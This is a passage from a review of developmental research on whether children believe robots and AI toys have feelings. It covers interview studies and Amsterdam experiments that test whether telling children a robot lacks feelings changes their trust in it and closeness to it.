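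Hiding the operator probably also made children more likely to believe that Robovie had feelings. Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. This was true, but 81 percent of the children said that the other child was wrong. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which 5- and 7-year-olds credited a robot dog with more emotion when it seemed to act by itself than when someone steered it by remote control. AI toys do talk without an operator, and a child who realizes this may be more likely to believe that they have feelings.

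### Being alive, thinking and feeling

In *Robots and Rodents*, Jipson and Gelman asked 3-, 4- and 5-year-olds and adults about items that differed in whether they were alive, whether they had a face and how they behaved. Even the 3-year-olds distinguished typical living things from typical non-living ones when asked about biological properties. From age 4, children did so for every kind of property the researchers asked about.

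Unlike most objects, a robot dog has a face and moves by itself. According to Kahn and colleagues, 4- and 5-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to the robot dog but did attribute psychological and perceptual abilities to it. The word "alive" is a poor guide to what children of that age think, since many don't consistently count plants as living until about age 7.

A robot's behaviour affects some of these beliefs more than others. Somanader (2008), in *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, showed each preschooler one of three robots that differed in how closely they resembled a living thing. The more lifelike the robot's behaviour, the more often children said yes to questions about its psychology. Their answers about biology and mechanics hardly changed. A designer can therefore probably get a 4-year-old to see more feeling in a toy by making it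 more expressive, while she remains just as sure that it is a machine.

Flanagan and colleagues looked for answers that tended to go together. For Nao, hunger, pain and fear formed one group, so a child who thought the robot could get hungry was also likely to think it could be scared. Thinking and choosing to move belonged to a second group. For Alexa, which hardly has a body, being upset and having feelings went with thinking instead of with hunger and pain. The children seemed to think Alexa could be upset but not hurt.

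This is relevant to the Amsterdam guessing game in which Nao explained that robots need electricity instead of food. Hearing that might make a child slightly less likely to think a humanoid gets frightened. It would probably have less effect on beliefs about a talking speaker, because the feelings children attribute to it don't depend on a body that needs food. Flanagan and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

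Children rated each device on a scale from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person). Nao scored 2.08, slightly on the computer side, and the ratings did not change significantly with age, but belief that Nao could feel hunger, pain and fear fell steeply as children got older. A 5-year-old and a 10-year-old may therefore agree about what sort of thing Nao is but disagree about whether it can be scared. This is a good reason for a robot not to rely on "I'm a machine" to tell a younger child that it has no feelings.

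### Beliefs at different ages

Children aged 3 to 5 attribute the most feeling to robots, but researchers know the least about this age group. The youngest children in Flanagan and colleagues' study were 4, and Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's first picture-sorting study included only three 3-year-olds. Across all ages, the children in Flanagan and colleagues' study gave Nao an average score of 0.83 on the 0-to-3 scale for hunger, pain, fear and similar experiences. Scores for the three devices fell by 0.18 to 0.25 points with each year of age, most steeply for Nao. A linear estimate from these figures gives Nao a score of about 1.7 among 4-year-olds and near zero among 11-year-olds.

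Younger children also like robots that seem to have minds. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18 a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Some saw its very humanlike face, and the others saw only the wiring at the back. The researchers asked whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made the child feel weird or happy. Ratings of another robot, Nao, served as a baseline. Children found the humanlike view creepier than the mechanical one only from about age 9.

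According to an account of the research by WWNO (2017), a New Orleans public radio station, younger children preferred a robot when they believed it could think and make decisions. Older children and adults found a robot creepier the more it seemed to have a mind, especially one with humanlike feelings. If this holds for talking toys, a toy's claim to have feelings will appeal most to the children least likely to doubt it.

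The 3-to-5 age group also produced a result that doesn't fit the general decline. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which 5-year-olds said that people have brains but robots, computers and dolls do not. Children of 7 and 11 thought that a robot did have a brain, though not quite a human one. The older children may have meant something like a computer chip. If so, they could credit a robot with more of a brain but less feeling than younger children do, and asking about brains would be a poor way to find out whether children think a robot can be sad.

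Between ages 6 and 8, children begin to draw on what they know about how devices work. A 6-year-old in Flanagan and colleagues' study said that Alexa can't get upset because "I tried it before", and Alexa had only said that it wasn't sure about that. A 7-year-old said that Roomba has to move whether it likes it or not, because people send it to clean. By around 8, children were starting to recognise that a device's programming limits what it can do.

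Harm was an exception. When the researchers described Nao hurting someone's toe while moving about as usual, 82 percent of all the children said it could have chosen not to. Children did not begin to think that programming might leave a robot no choice even when it hurt someone until about age 10. So an 8-year-old may understand that Nao plays only the game someone set it to play, and still expect it to be careful with people. That expectation could be unsafe with a toy that can't detect where people's feet are.

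The studies' results differ most for children aged 9 to 12. By the straight-line estimate, a 9-year-old would give Nao an average of about 0.5 out of 3 for feelings and sensations such as hunger, pain and fear, yet two-thirds of the 9-year-olds who met Robovie said that it had feelings. Several things could explain the difference. Flanagan and colleagues averaged feelings with hunger and tickling, which few older children would say a robot can feel. The children in their study watched a video of Nao reciting lines from a film, while Robovie spent a quarter of an hour with each child and then begged. The Robovie study also took place before voice assistants were common in homes.

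Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between 9- and 12-year-olds on their combined scores for Robovie's mental, social or moral standing. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, but many still believed Robovie had such standing. The researchers therefore reject the idea that children simply grow out of a mistake, though they had no adult group to show whether the beliefs last. A persuasive robot can probably sustain such beliefs in children who are years too old to be convinced by a short video.

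Most experiments on telling children that a robot has no feelings involve 7- to 10-year-olds. Many children that age are already working out what a machine's programming allows. A 4-year-old would start with a stronger belief that the robot has feelings and less knowledge to check it against, so an explanation that works on an 8-year-old may not work on her.

### A new category or a game of pretence

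When the interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 percent of the children said yes and 48 percent said no. The other 38 percent refused to choose. One said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Kahn and colleagues suggest that children may be forming a new category for things like Robovie, though they call the idea highly speculative. They compare the interviewer's question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow, when the sensible answer is neither and a bit of both.

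Picture sorting offers some support. In the second study by Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, children put the storytelling robot Tega near the middle of the line both before and after eight sessions with it, so the placement was not just a first impression. But the average could also fall in the middle if some children placed Tega near the woman and others placed it near the table. A child who doesn't know may also say "in between."

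The children may instead have been pretending. Kahn and colleagues discuss a version of this explanation by Herbert Clark, who argued in 2008 that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play. An audience can grieve for King Lear while knowing that he is played by an actor. If children treat robots the same way, a girl who says that Robovie was frightened is describing what happened in the story. The defence of robots as puppets or stage magic depends on children thinking in roughly this way.

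Kahn and colleagues think the children in their study were probably not pretending, because most kept to their answers for more than an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain, and they had also behaved socially towards the robot. But neither point rules out pretending. Children can keep up a game for an hour, especially when every adult in the room is playing along, and a child who was pretending would also hug the robot.

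Severson's follow-up is better evidence. She interviewed 7- and 10-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about comparison items that included a stuffed animal. When a child said that Pleo could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could feel when someone touched it. Children who were asked this about the stuffed animal said that they were pretending, but those who credited Pleo with social and moral qualities said that they were not pretending about Pleo. Her doctoral dissertation is unpublished and included nobody under 7, although 3- to 5-year-olds spend much of their day in pretend games. The same question might not work with them, because a 3-year-old may not be able to stop playing to describe the game.

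Researchers could separate the two readings more directly by looking for beliefs that last after the game ends. If a girl believes her toy bear is lonely, she should show it when she isn't playing, for example by asking her father at breakfast whether the bear was all right overnight. The belief should also affect what she is willing to give up. A researcher could let her give up some of her own stickers to keep a light on for the robot, then offer the same choice for a stuffed animal that she admits is pretend. If she gave up stickers for the robot but not for the stuffed animal, it would be hard to say she was only playing.

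The idea that children put robots in a new category needs a different test, because a child can believe a robot has feelings without a settled idea of what robots are. An interviewer could offer "neither" and "I don't know" as separate answers, ask about several unfamiliar robots, and repeat the questions a week later. Children with a real category in mind should give the same answers again and agree about which abilities the robots share, while those who were only unsure should change their answers.

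Some children may switch between believing a robot has feelings and pretending it does, even within one conversation. They also use imagination to understand a real friend's feelings, so they may not notice the switch. The difference matters a great deal to whoever writes a toy's lines, because "I don't really get lonely" corrects a child who believes the toy is lonely but interrupts a child who is pretending.

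### Problems with asking children

Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't rule out this bias. Their scoring makes the problem worse, because a child who answered at random would average 1 out of 3: half her answers would be 0 and the rest would average 2. On questions about thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad, children averaged 1.19 for Nao and 1.06 for Alexa. Those averages alone are weak evidence that children think either device has a mind.

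A yes bias can't explain everything. It should raise scores for every device and every property, but Roomba scored only 0.35 for pain, fear and other experiences. Somanader's preschoolers said yes more often to psychological questions about lifelike robots but not to biological ones, a distinction that a child who said yes to everything would not have made. The bias may well exaggerate how much feeling 4-year-olds see in robots, but they would probably see some without it.

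The wording can also push a child towards an answer. Kahn and colleagues asked whether children would feel they needed to comfort Robovie if it told them "I'm sad", and 81 percent said yes. That question presents the robot as sad, so it tests only what children think a decent person would do. Explaining a term can have unexpected effects. Flanagan and colleagues told 16 children who were confused by the word "programmed" that it means someone made the device do something. Those children were more likely than the others to say that a device could go against its programming. Their initial confusion may explain this, and the group was small, but a toy maker shouldn't assume that children will understand one sentence about programming.

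Questions about fair treatment have a different weakness, because children can object to hitting an expensive machine without believing it has feelings. One 10-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that yelling at a device was wrong because "the microphone sensors might break". Another said the robot would feel really sad. Both answers count as support for moral treatment. Earlier studies had the same problem when they asked whether it was all right to throw away AIBO, a robot dog that cost about $1,500.

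Kahn and colleagues tried to rule out concern for a human owner by asking children to imagine that aliens had landed on an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. Even then, 79 percent said that the aliens should not crush Robovie for recycling, though some of them may just have disliked the waste.

Children's interview answers also may not match their behavior. More than half of the Robovie children said it had been wrong to put the robot in the closet, but only about 3 percent said anything of substance while it was happening. They had reason to keep quiet, since an adult was in charge and it was over quickly. The researchers never staged the scene with a person in the robot's place, so nobody knows whether the children would have spoken up then.

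In other studies, children seem to treat robots more generously than their beliefs would predict. Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, had 147 children aged 5 to 12 play an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. In this game, one player proposes how to split a reward, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The players took turns over repeated rounds, so a child could answer a generous or mean offer with a similar one.

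The children reciprocated about as much with the robot as with the other child. Those aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children, whichever partner they had. This differs from the pattern in the interviews, where belief in robots' feelings falls with age. A child's fairness towards a robot may therefore depend more on how she treats partners in general than on what she thinks the robot feels. Children of different ages also differed in how close they felt to the robot, how much they trusted it and how supportive they found it.

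Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, ran a pilot study with 22 schoolchildren in Paris, aged about 8 on average. Each child chose beads for a necklace and showed them to a small humanoid robot, which reacted by looking happy or sad without speaking. When it looked sad, the children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials, and when it looked happy, they kept the bead in 117 of 132. The researchers interpret this as children adapting to the robot's apparent emotional state. But the children were making the necklace together with the robot, and its expression was the only feedback they had. They may have read a sad expression as "wrong bead", and the researchers did not run a version in which a red light, rather than a sad expression, signalled a wrong bead.

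## Experiments in which children are told that a robot has no feelings

Interviews show what children believe about a robot, but not whether an explanation would change their minds. To test this, researchers explain the robot to some children and not to others, then compare the two groups. In early experiments, the explanation made hardly any difference. In later experiments in Amsterdam, it had a large effect on what children thought a robot was, and a smaller and less certain effect on how they felt about it.

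### Early attempts

Scassellati's demonstration of Cog was part of a larger project. In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues describe how sixty children met Cog and a second MIT humanoid, Kismet, in the summer of 2001. The paper gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, although Turkle's 2007 essay gives the youngest age as 5. The paper calls both robots relational artifacts, meaning objects that present themselves as having states of mind that change with the company they are in. According to van Straten and colleagues, neither explaining the technology to the children nor letting them control the robot weakened their feelings of companionship. The interviewers asked open questions about whether the robot was alive and could be a friend, so a child who had become slightly less sure could have given the same answer as before.

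In a study that van Straten and colleagues also summarise, Bumby and Dautenhahn let children watch someone program a robot and told them how it worked. The children still credited it with feelings and free will. But they discussed the robot in groups, which the researchers thought might have influenced the findings. A child who hears a classmate call the robot happy may agree.

In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues worked with younger children and varied only how an adult introduced the robot. Their 22 participants, aged 3 to 7, met Tega, the fluffy storytelling robot. With some children, the adult spoke to Tega directly and called it the child's new friend. With the others, the adult said "You are going to play a game with it" and referred to Tega as the robot. All the children then looked at funny pictures and sorted shapes with Tega for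 about ten minutes.

The introduction made no difference to what the children said about the robot. Across both groups, all the children thought it could be happy, 70 percent thought it could be sad, and 94 percent thought it could be their friend. With about 11 children in each group, only a very large difference would have been noticeable. The introduction was also mild, as the adult never said that Tega lacked feelings. Tega then asked about the child's favourite colour, which most machines don't do.

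The researchers did find differences in where children looked, but the differences went in opposite directions. Children who had heard Tega described as a machine looked at it more during the picture task (46 percent of the time against 34 percent), while those who had met it as a friend looked at it more during one of its turns in the sorting game (49 percent against 20 percent). Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that a machine seemed more of a novelty at first, and that people look at their partner once a game involves conversation. Either explanation could be right, but the researchers compared speech, gaze, smiles, laughter and manners over several stages of the session, and with so many comparisons a couple of differences will probably turn up by chance.

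At the end, an adult interrupted Tega's turn and said it was time to put the robot in its box, much as Kahn and colleagues had done with Robovie and the closet. About two-thirds of these younger children thought that was all right, some because Tega lived in the box. Kory Westlund and colleagues attributed this to young children's deference to adults. The same deference might make a 4-year-old more likely to believe an adult who says a robot can't be sad, but no adult in this study told the children that.

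### Fourteen remarks from an adult

Van Straten and colleagues suspected that telling a child about a robot's wires and programs, as earlier researchers had done, might not change her belief that it gets sad. She can believe that people built the robot and control it, and also that it has a mind. In their 2020 experiment, they instead explained which mental capacities Nao lacks. They took the list of capacities from Hubbard, who drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work to set out what a machine would need to count as a person. It would have to be intelligent, be conscious of itself, build an identity, have emotions and understand other people.

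The researchers recruited 158 children at six Dutch primary schools and analysed the answers of 144, all aged 8 or 9. Nine of the 14 excluded children had taken a philosophy course about social robots the week before. Half of the 144, chosen at random, heard the explanations.

Nao said and did the same things for everyone. An adult sat beside it and spoke 14 times with each group, but about different things. After Nao's story, for example, she told one group that someone had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand, and told the other that fairytales often feature dragons and wizards. The scripts were 512 and 514 words long. A difference between the groups therefore can't be due to one getting more of the adult's attention or a longer session.

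Only about five of the 14 remarks concerned feelings, likes or wishes. The adult said, for instance, that Nao had no favourite colour and didn't care if it lost a game. In the others she said that Nao couldn't think, make up a riddle or imagine what children were thinking, and could only follow its program. She also told the child that swapping this Nao for another would make no noticeable difference.

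The adult demonstrated some of her remarks. At one point she turned Nao to face away from the child, and it carried on. Later it pointed in the wrong direction, and she explained that Nao "wanted to point to you" but didn't know where the child was, although a few minutes earlier she had said that robots don't want anything. The slip may be the translator's, but it suggests how hard it is to talk about a robot for 12 minutes without giving it wishes, even when following a script written to explain that it has none.

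A different researcher then interviewed each child. The table gives the average scores on scales from 1 to 5. Social presence is the feeling of being with a real person, and perceived similarity is how much the child agrees with statements such as "Nao thinks like me."

| Measure | Other remarks | Remarks about what Nao lacks | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 3.53 | 1.60 | 3.0 |
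| Animacy | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.3 |
| Perceived similarity | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.2 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
| Social presence | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.4 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.2 |

To put all six results on one scale, the last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much children's scores vary around their group's average. For trust, the standard deviations in the two groups were 0.53 and 0.94, which combine to about 0.76, and the difference of 0.44 points divided by 0.76 is roughly 0.6. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness.

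The figure for anthropomorphism is very large and probably inflated. An adult told the children that Nao "can't be happy or sad", and minutes later the interviewer asked whether they agreed that "Nao can be happy and angry." A child could answer correctly by remembering the lesson, regardless of what she felt about the robot.

Van Straten and colleagues saw this problem and checked the result against another anthropomorphism scale with different wording. That scale also showed a very large difference, about 2.1 standard deviations, but one of its four statements was "Nao is like a machine", which the adult had also said. The difference was smaller when children answered a more general question by marking where Nao belonged on a line with nine positions between a picture of two people and a picture of a laptop. After 14 remarks, those who had heard what Nao lacks still put it at 6.0 on average,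 closer to the middle of the line than to the laptop. The others put it at 5.0, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

These children had evidently learned something that the children in the early studies had not. Van Straten and colleagues offer two explanations: their study addressed the robot's mind directly, and five-point answers detect changes that yes-or-no answers would miss. Repetition may matter as much as either, since the adult in Kory Westlund's study introduced Tega once, while the adult in van Straten's study corrected the child's impression more than once a minute.

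### How large a loss of closeness the experiment could have missed

Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's friendship with a robot doesn't depend on what they think the robot is. They point out that children of this age feel close to television characters and pets, and that some have imaginary companions or are attached to an object. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

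Before recruiting anyone, the researchers calculated how many children they would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect (f = 0.25). With two groups, f is half the standardised difference, so this is a difference of 0.5. Detecting it takes 128 children, and they had 144.

The difference in closeness was only 0.14 points, or 0.19 standard deviations. If the true difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 144 children has roughly a 22 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. An 80 percent chance would require nearly 800 children.

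The published figures also give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference, from a loss of 0.38 points to a gain of 0.10. Values in this range are reasonably compatible with the data. With five closeness statements, a loss of 0.38 would mean that a typical child moved down about two steps in total, for example from 4 to 3 on both "Nao is a friend" and "Nao and I are becoming friends." A loss that large would matter to someone designing a robot for children in hospital. The observed loss of 0.14 is less than one step on one statement.

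The true loss could also be smaller than 0.14, because the comparison group's closeness score may have been a little too high. The adult told that group about soccer matches on television, and children who played soccer often became excited. The researchers note that this may have made those children feel closer to Nao.

*Can You Help Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 children aged 6 to 10, who felt closer to a robot that responded emotionally to a problem if it also asked them for help. A robot's behavior can therefore affect closeness within one session, so the shortness of a single meeting doesn't alone explain the steady closeness scores in Amsterdam.

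### Revealing the operator

The 14 remarks did not mention that a research assistant was controlling Nao. The children learned this only afterwards, and most had not noticed. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports another Amsterdam experiment, which tested whether knowing this makes a difference. The 168 children, aged 7 to 10, each met Nao once. The experiment divided them into four groups, according to whether they knew that a person was operating Nao and whether Nao described itself to them.

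Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike, but no less alive. Neither knowing about the operator nor Nao's self-description significantly affected children's closeness to Nao or their trust in it. Each comparison was between two groups of about 84 children, so a drop in trust as large as the one in 2020 would very probably have shown up. A small drop in closeness could again have gone unnoticed.

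Trust survived, which is a little surprising because the child had learned that the robot wasn't really speaking for itself. Perhaps she transferred her trust to the operator. If a pleasant adult is choosing Nao's words, "I feel that Nao can keep one of my secrets" may seem as reasonable as before. The result is useful to hospitals and schools that run robots by remote control, because it suggests they could tell children about the operator without losing much of their trust. It doesn't directly apply to an AI toy, which has no operator.

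### When the robot itself does the explaining

In 2023, van Straten and colleagues tested 276 children aged 8 to 10, nearly twice as many as in 2020. The robot itself told some of the children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The others met a robot that did not give this information. This time the explanation reduced both trust and closeness.

The size of the loss matters more to a designer than its statistical significance, and the sample size puts a lower limit on it. If the children were split evenly, with 138 in each group, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations or more would be significant in a simple comparison. That is about 0.17 points on the five-point scale if closeness scores varied as much as they had in 2020. A loss only slightly larger than the 0.14 points in the earlier experiment could therefore have been significant in this one, though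 the true loss may be much larger.

The researchers also used mediation analysis to examine how the explanation affected closeness. They first estimated how much the explanation lowered a belief, such as anthropomorphism, the belief that the robot has human qualities. They then estimated how strongly that belief was associated with closeness among children who had heard the same thing. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the loss of closeness that seems to pass through the belief. In a hypothetical example, if the explanation lowers anthropomorphism by 1 point, and children who score 1 point lower on anthropomorphism tend to score 0.2 points lower on closeness, the indirect effect is a loss of 0.2 points of closeness.

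Anthropomorphism helped explain both children's closeness to the robot and their trust in it, while perceived similarity helped explain only closeness. This makes some intuitive sense, since a child may want a friend who is like her but doesn't need the school doctor to be like her to trust him.

But mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment it comes from. The researchers chose at random which children heard the explanation, but they couldn't randomly assign children to see the robot as similar to themselves. A child may credit a robot with feelings because she has grown fond of it, and the analysis can't easily distinguish this from the reverse. In their 2020 paper, van Straten and colleagues had themselves cited Turkle's view that an emotional connection leads children to see a robot as humanlike.

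The 2020 results also fit poorly with this route. Anthropomorphism fell by almost two points and closeness by only 0.14, but if closeness depended on anthropomorphism, it should have fallen further. The two experiments could be reconciled if many of the children in 2020 repeated what the adult had taught them but continued to respond to Nao much as before. The drop in their anthropomorphism scores would then exaggerate the change in their beliefs.

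### Why the two results for closeness differ

The simplest explanation is the difference in sample size. A loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation would fit both experiments, since it is well within the range consistent with the 2020 data and large enough to be significant with 276 children. The fact that only one result was significant doesn't by itself show that the experiments found different things, and it isn't enough evidence to conclude that adults can explain robots safely but robots can't.

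The speaker may still matter. In 2020 somebody else made dry remarks about the cheerful robot the child was playing with, while in 2023 the robot gave the disclaimers itself. A child who hears from an adult that Nao doesn't like anyone can take it as a fact about machines, but if Nao says it, she may feel rejected. Another possible explanation is that the disclaimers change how the robot behaves during play. *Child–robot relationship formation* links closeness to a robot's responsiveness and role. A robot that spends part of a short session describing its own limits may spend less of it responding to the child, and may seem more like a lecturer than a playmate.

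On credibility alone, one would have expected the opposite result, since an adult's explanation should carry more weight with a child than a robot's.

A difference in what the children were told is a less plausible explanation. The 2023 robot talked about being a machine as well as about the capacities it lacked, but the adult in 2020 had also said repeatedly that Nao was a machine. She had even shown the child Nao's failures, which should have made the message stronger.

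More recent work suggests that a description from someone other than the robot can make children less eager to be its friend, at least before they have met it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four Naos that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one could understand things with its mind, one could feel happiness, sadness and love in its heart, one could feel hunger and pain in its body, and one could do none of these. In their second study, with 96 children, the experimenter also spelled out what each robot lacked and checked that the child had understood.

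The children then rated how much they would like to be friends with each robot, from 0 to 3. The robot with a mind but no feelings averaged 2.03, about the same as the robot with feelings but no mind (1.98), although children rated the robot with feelings as nicer (2.45 against 1.94). The robot that could feel only hunger, pain and other bodily states averaged 1.75 as a friend, and the robot with no capacities was clearly below the rest at 1.27.

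These children never played with the robots, and comparing four of them side by side probably exaggerated the differences. A toy company also couldn't honestly use the second robot's description, which included the claim that it understands things "like you". Still, the result suggests that the Amsterdam scripts may have been harsher than honesty requires. The adult in 2020 told children that Nao couldn't feel, think, choose, talk properly or really play. A robot could just as truthfully say that it has no feelings but can tell forty riddles, and it might lose less of a child's affection.

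Researchers could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the content by having an adult give the explanation to one group of children and the robot give it in the same words to another, each with its own comparison group. They would need over 3,000 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the robot's explanation reduces closeness by 0.2 standard deviations more than the adult's does. Several universities could test that many together, but it is far more than one research group could test by visiting schools with one Nao.

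*The next best friend*, a dissertation from the Amsterdam project, concludes that transparency can to some extent change how children see a robot and relate to it, but does not prevent them from forming a relationship with it. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

### A robot that seems to know it has no self

In 2020, van Straten and colleagues kept the robot Nao from explaining itself to children, partly because hearing a robot say that it lacked self-consciousness would suggest to a child that it was self-conscious.

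One of the questionnaire's four statements measuring anthropomorphism was "Nao knows that Nao is a robot." A child who has just heard the robot say that it is a robot has good reason to agree, and agreeing would raise her anthropomorphism score. A clearer explanation from the robot would therefore raise scores on that item.

The paradox is weaker than it looks, because machines often report on themselves without anybody thinking they are self-aware. A printer displays a message that it is out of paper, and a phone displays one that its battery is low. Someone at the company wrote the message, and the machine shows it when a sensor trips. "I have no feelings" can work in the same way, as a notice from the maker that uses the word "I". Most adults would read it as one. An 8-year-old may not, because the robot, unlike a printer, has just asked her name and chatted with her for ten minutes.

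The later experiments suggest that a robot's use of "I" is mostly a theoretical problem for children of about 8 to 10, since it did not cancel the robot's message in either experiment. In the 2023 experiment, children who heard the robot deny having human capacities saw it as less humanlike, as intended. In the operator experiment, children whose robot described itself saw it as less similar to themselves, although *The wizard and I* had raised the possibility that self-description encourages children to see a robot as a social being with a mind.

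Two doubts remain about AI toys. Nao stops after reciting its denial, but a toy with a language model will answer the child's next question. If a 6-year-old asks "Are you sad that you can't feel?", a thoughtful and fluent reply could suggest the inner life that the toy has just denied. A younger child may also not understand that somebody wrote the toy's words in advance, so the comparison with a printer would mean nothing to her. One way around both problems is to have someone else tell the child that the toy has no feelings. A parent could read a card from the box aloud, or the toy could play a recording in a voice that is plainly not its own.

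### Whether lower trust is a loss

In both experiments in which children heard that the robot lacked certain capacities, they trusted it less. Whether this is bad for them depends on what they had trusted it to do.

In the 2020 experiment, children in the comparison group spent 12 minutes with a robot that a stranger was controlling remotely, then rated its honesty and discretion 4.33 out of 5 on average. Little in that time seems to justify so much trust. The other group's average of 3.89 is still high, but it may simply be more accurate, since children have good reason to doubt that an AI toy can keep a secret.

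Van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have lost trust in Nao because they thought it was hiding something. Nao had left out what it lacked, and the adult kept supplying the missing information. If this explanation is right, a robot that disclosed the information itself should not have lost the children's trust. But trust also fell in the 2023 study, when the robot volunteered the information, so evasiveness can't be the only reason.

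A child might also have rated Nao lower because the question no longer made sense. If a robot only says what somebody put in its computer, it is neither honest nor dishonest, and a careful 9-year-old could well choose a middling answer to "I feel that Nao is honest." That answer would count as a loss of trust on the scale even if the child was not disappointed in the robot.

Trust scores were 0.44 points lower on average in the group that heard what Nao lacked, and they were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.94 against 0.53 in the comparison group. Some children seem to have lost a good deal of trust and others perhaps hardly any, so the average drop may describe few of them well. A hospital would want to know which children lost the most.

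Losing trust in a robot would harm children if they stopped believing it about things it gets right. A child in hospital might ignore a robot that correctly tells her the scan won't hurt. The Amsterdam scale doesn't measure that kind of belief, but Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did, in a third study in which pictured robots gave different names to unfamiliar objects. From about age seven and a half, children were more likely to believe the robot with a mind than the robot with feelings. If children that age already separate knowing from feeling, they would probably still believe a robot about facts after it admitted having no feelings, provided it didn't also say that it can't think. Other experiments have tested how well children learn from a candid robot.

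How a robot presents a limitation may matter too. Children in the *Can You Help Me* experiment trusted a robot more if it responded to a problem by asking for their help than if it only mentioned the problem. Nobody seems to have tried this with a lack of feelings, but a robot could easily say "I can't tell how you feel, so will you tell me?" instead of "I can't tell how you feel."

Some scholars doubt that transparency is always desirable. Van Straten and colleagues cite Collins, who criticised words such as "deception" and "vulnerability" as vague and argued that the benefits of believing a robot is alive should be considered. A frightened child could benefit from that belief. None of the Amsterdam experiments measured such benefits, since the children were at school, in good spirits, and meeting Nao only for fun.

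### What one meeting leaves open

Each child in these experiments met the robot once. The 2020 interview followed within minutes, when the children could still recall the adult's remarks almost perfectly. No one interviewed them again a week later. A later comparison could hardly have been made, because once all the children in a school had taken part, the researchers explained to everyone what Nao was and how it worked. This was the right way to treat the children, but it left no uninformed group.

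At home, the effect could weaken or grow. A child may forget the explanation after a few evenings of bedtime stories, or the toy's repetitive answers may gradually convince her of what she at first only half believed. Closeness also means something different after 12 minutes, when the child has enjoyed a guessing game, than after six months, when she may have built part of her day around the toy. A parent can therefore infer little about the second kind of closeness from a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in the first.

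The setting was also unusually favourable to the explanation, because Nao followed a script that never contradicted the adult. An AI toy might tell a child that it has no feelings and later say that it missed her, and no Amsterdam experiment shows which statement she would believe. Van Straten and colleagues caution that children may think of a robot in less social terms when they meet it for lessons or medical care, so an explanation might affect closeness differently there.

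The biggest gap in the evidence concerns younger children. The researchers argued that information could change children's view of a robot, citing evidence that children get better at telling what is real from what is not, especially in the media, from about age 8 or 9. They therefore tested the explanation on children who were likely to be able to use it. Many toy buyers have younger children in mind, but the only comparable study of children that young, the one with Tega, had 22 participants and never mentioned feelings. Repeating the Amsterdam experiments with 4-year-olds would require both a simpler script and a more sensitive measure, because the smiley faces and picture sorting that researchers use at that age are too coarse to detect the small loss of closeness in question.

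## Experiments comparing robots with invented feelings and robots without them

The Amsterdam researchers compared children who heard that a robot lacks feelings with children who heard nothing on the subject. Many designers instead write feelings, hobbies and friends into the robot's lines. Leaving these inventions out for the sake of honesty could mean that children learn less or are less fond of the robot. The few relevant experiments suggest that it reduces learning little and may reduce fondness more, though most were too small to measure these effects well.

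### Why designers invent feelings

When one person confides in another, the listener tends to share something about equally personal in return. Psychologists call this reciprocal self-disclosure and think it helps people become close. A designer can use it by having the robot confide first. If a robot says it was nervous about joining a new class, a shy 9-year-old may talk about her own first day, and she may then feel closer to the robot.

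Wright, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, describe other uses for a backstory, meaning information about a robot's personal history. It can hold people's interest, explain the robot's actions, or excuse a technical fault. A backstory can be entirely false, as when a robot posed as a student from another country, or true, as when a robot describes what it did that day. Wright and colleagues note that few researchers have checked whether a backstory has to be fictional to work.

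Reciprocal self-disclosure requires each speaker to have something to confide. Van Straten and colleagues distinguish self-disclosure, such as telling someone your fears, from self-description, which means giving facts you would be comfortable telling almost anyone, such as your home town. A robot has no fears, so a designer who wants it to confide must either invent some or find a true fact that sounds like a weakness.

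Teenagers do seem to respond to a robot's invented feelings. Van Straten and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which high-school students felt closer to a robot that gradually revealed worry, embarrassment, stress and loneliness than to one that gave only facts. They also trusted the first robot more.

### Confiding true weaknesses

Van Straten and colleagues tested honest answers with 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child read Nao eight questions from a sheet, such as whether it had brothers and sisters. Nao gave some children plain facts, for example that there would one day be newer robots but no younger ones. It told others about its mechanical weaknesses, for example that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and introduced some of these answers with "I usually don't talk about this, but".

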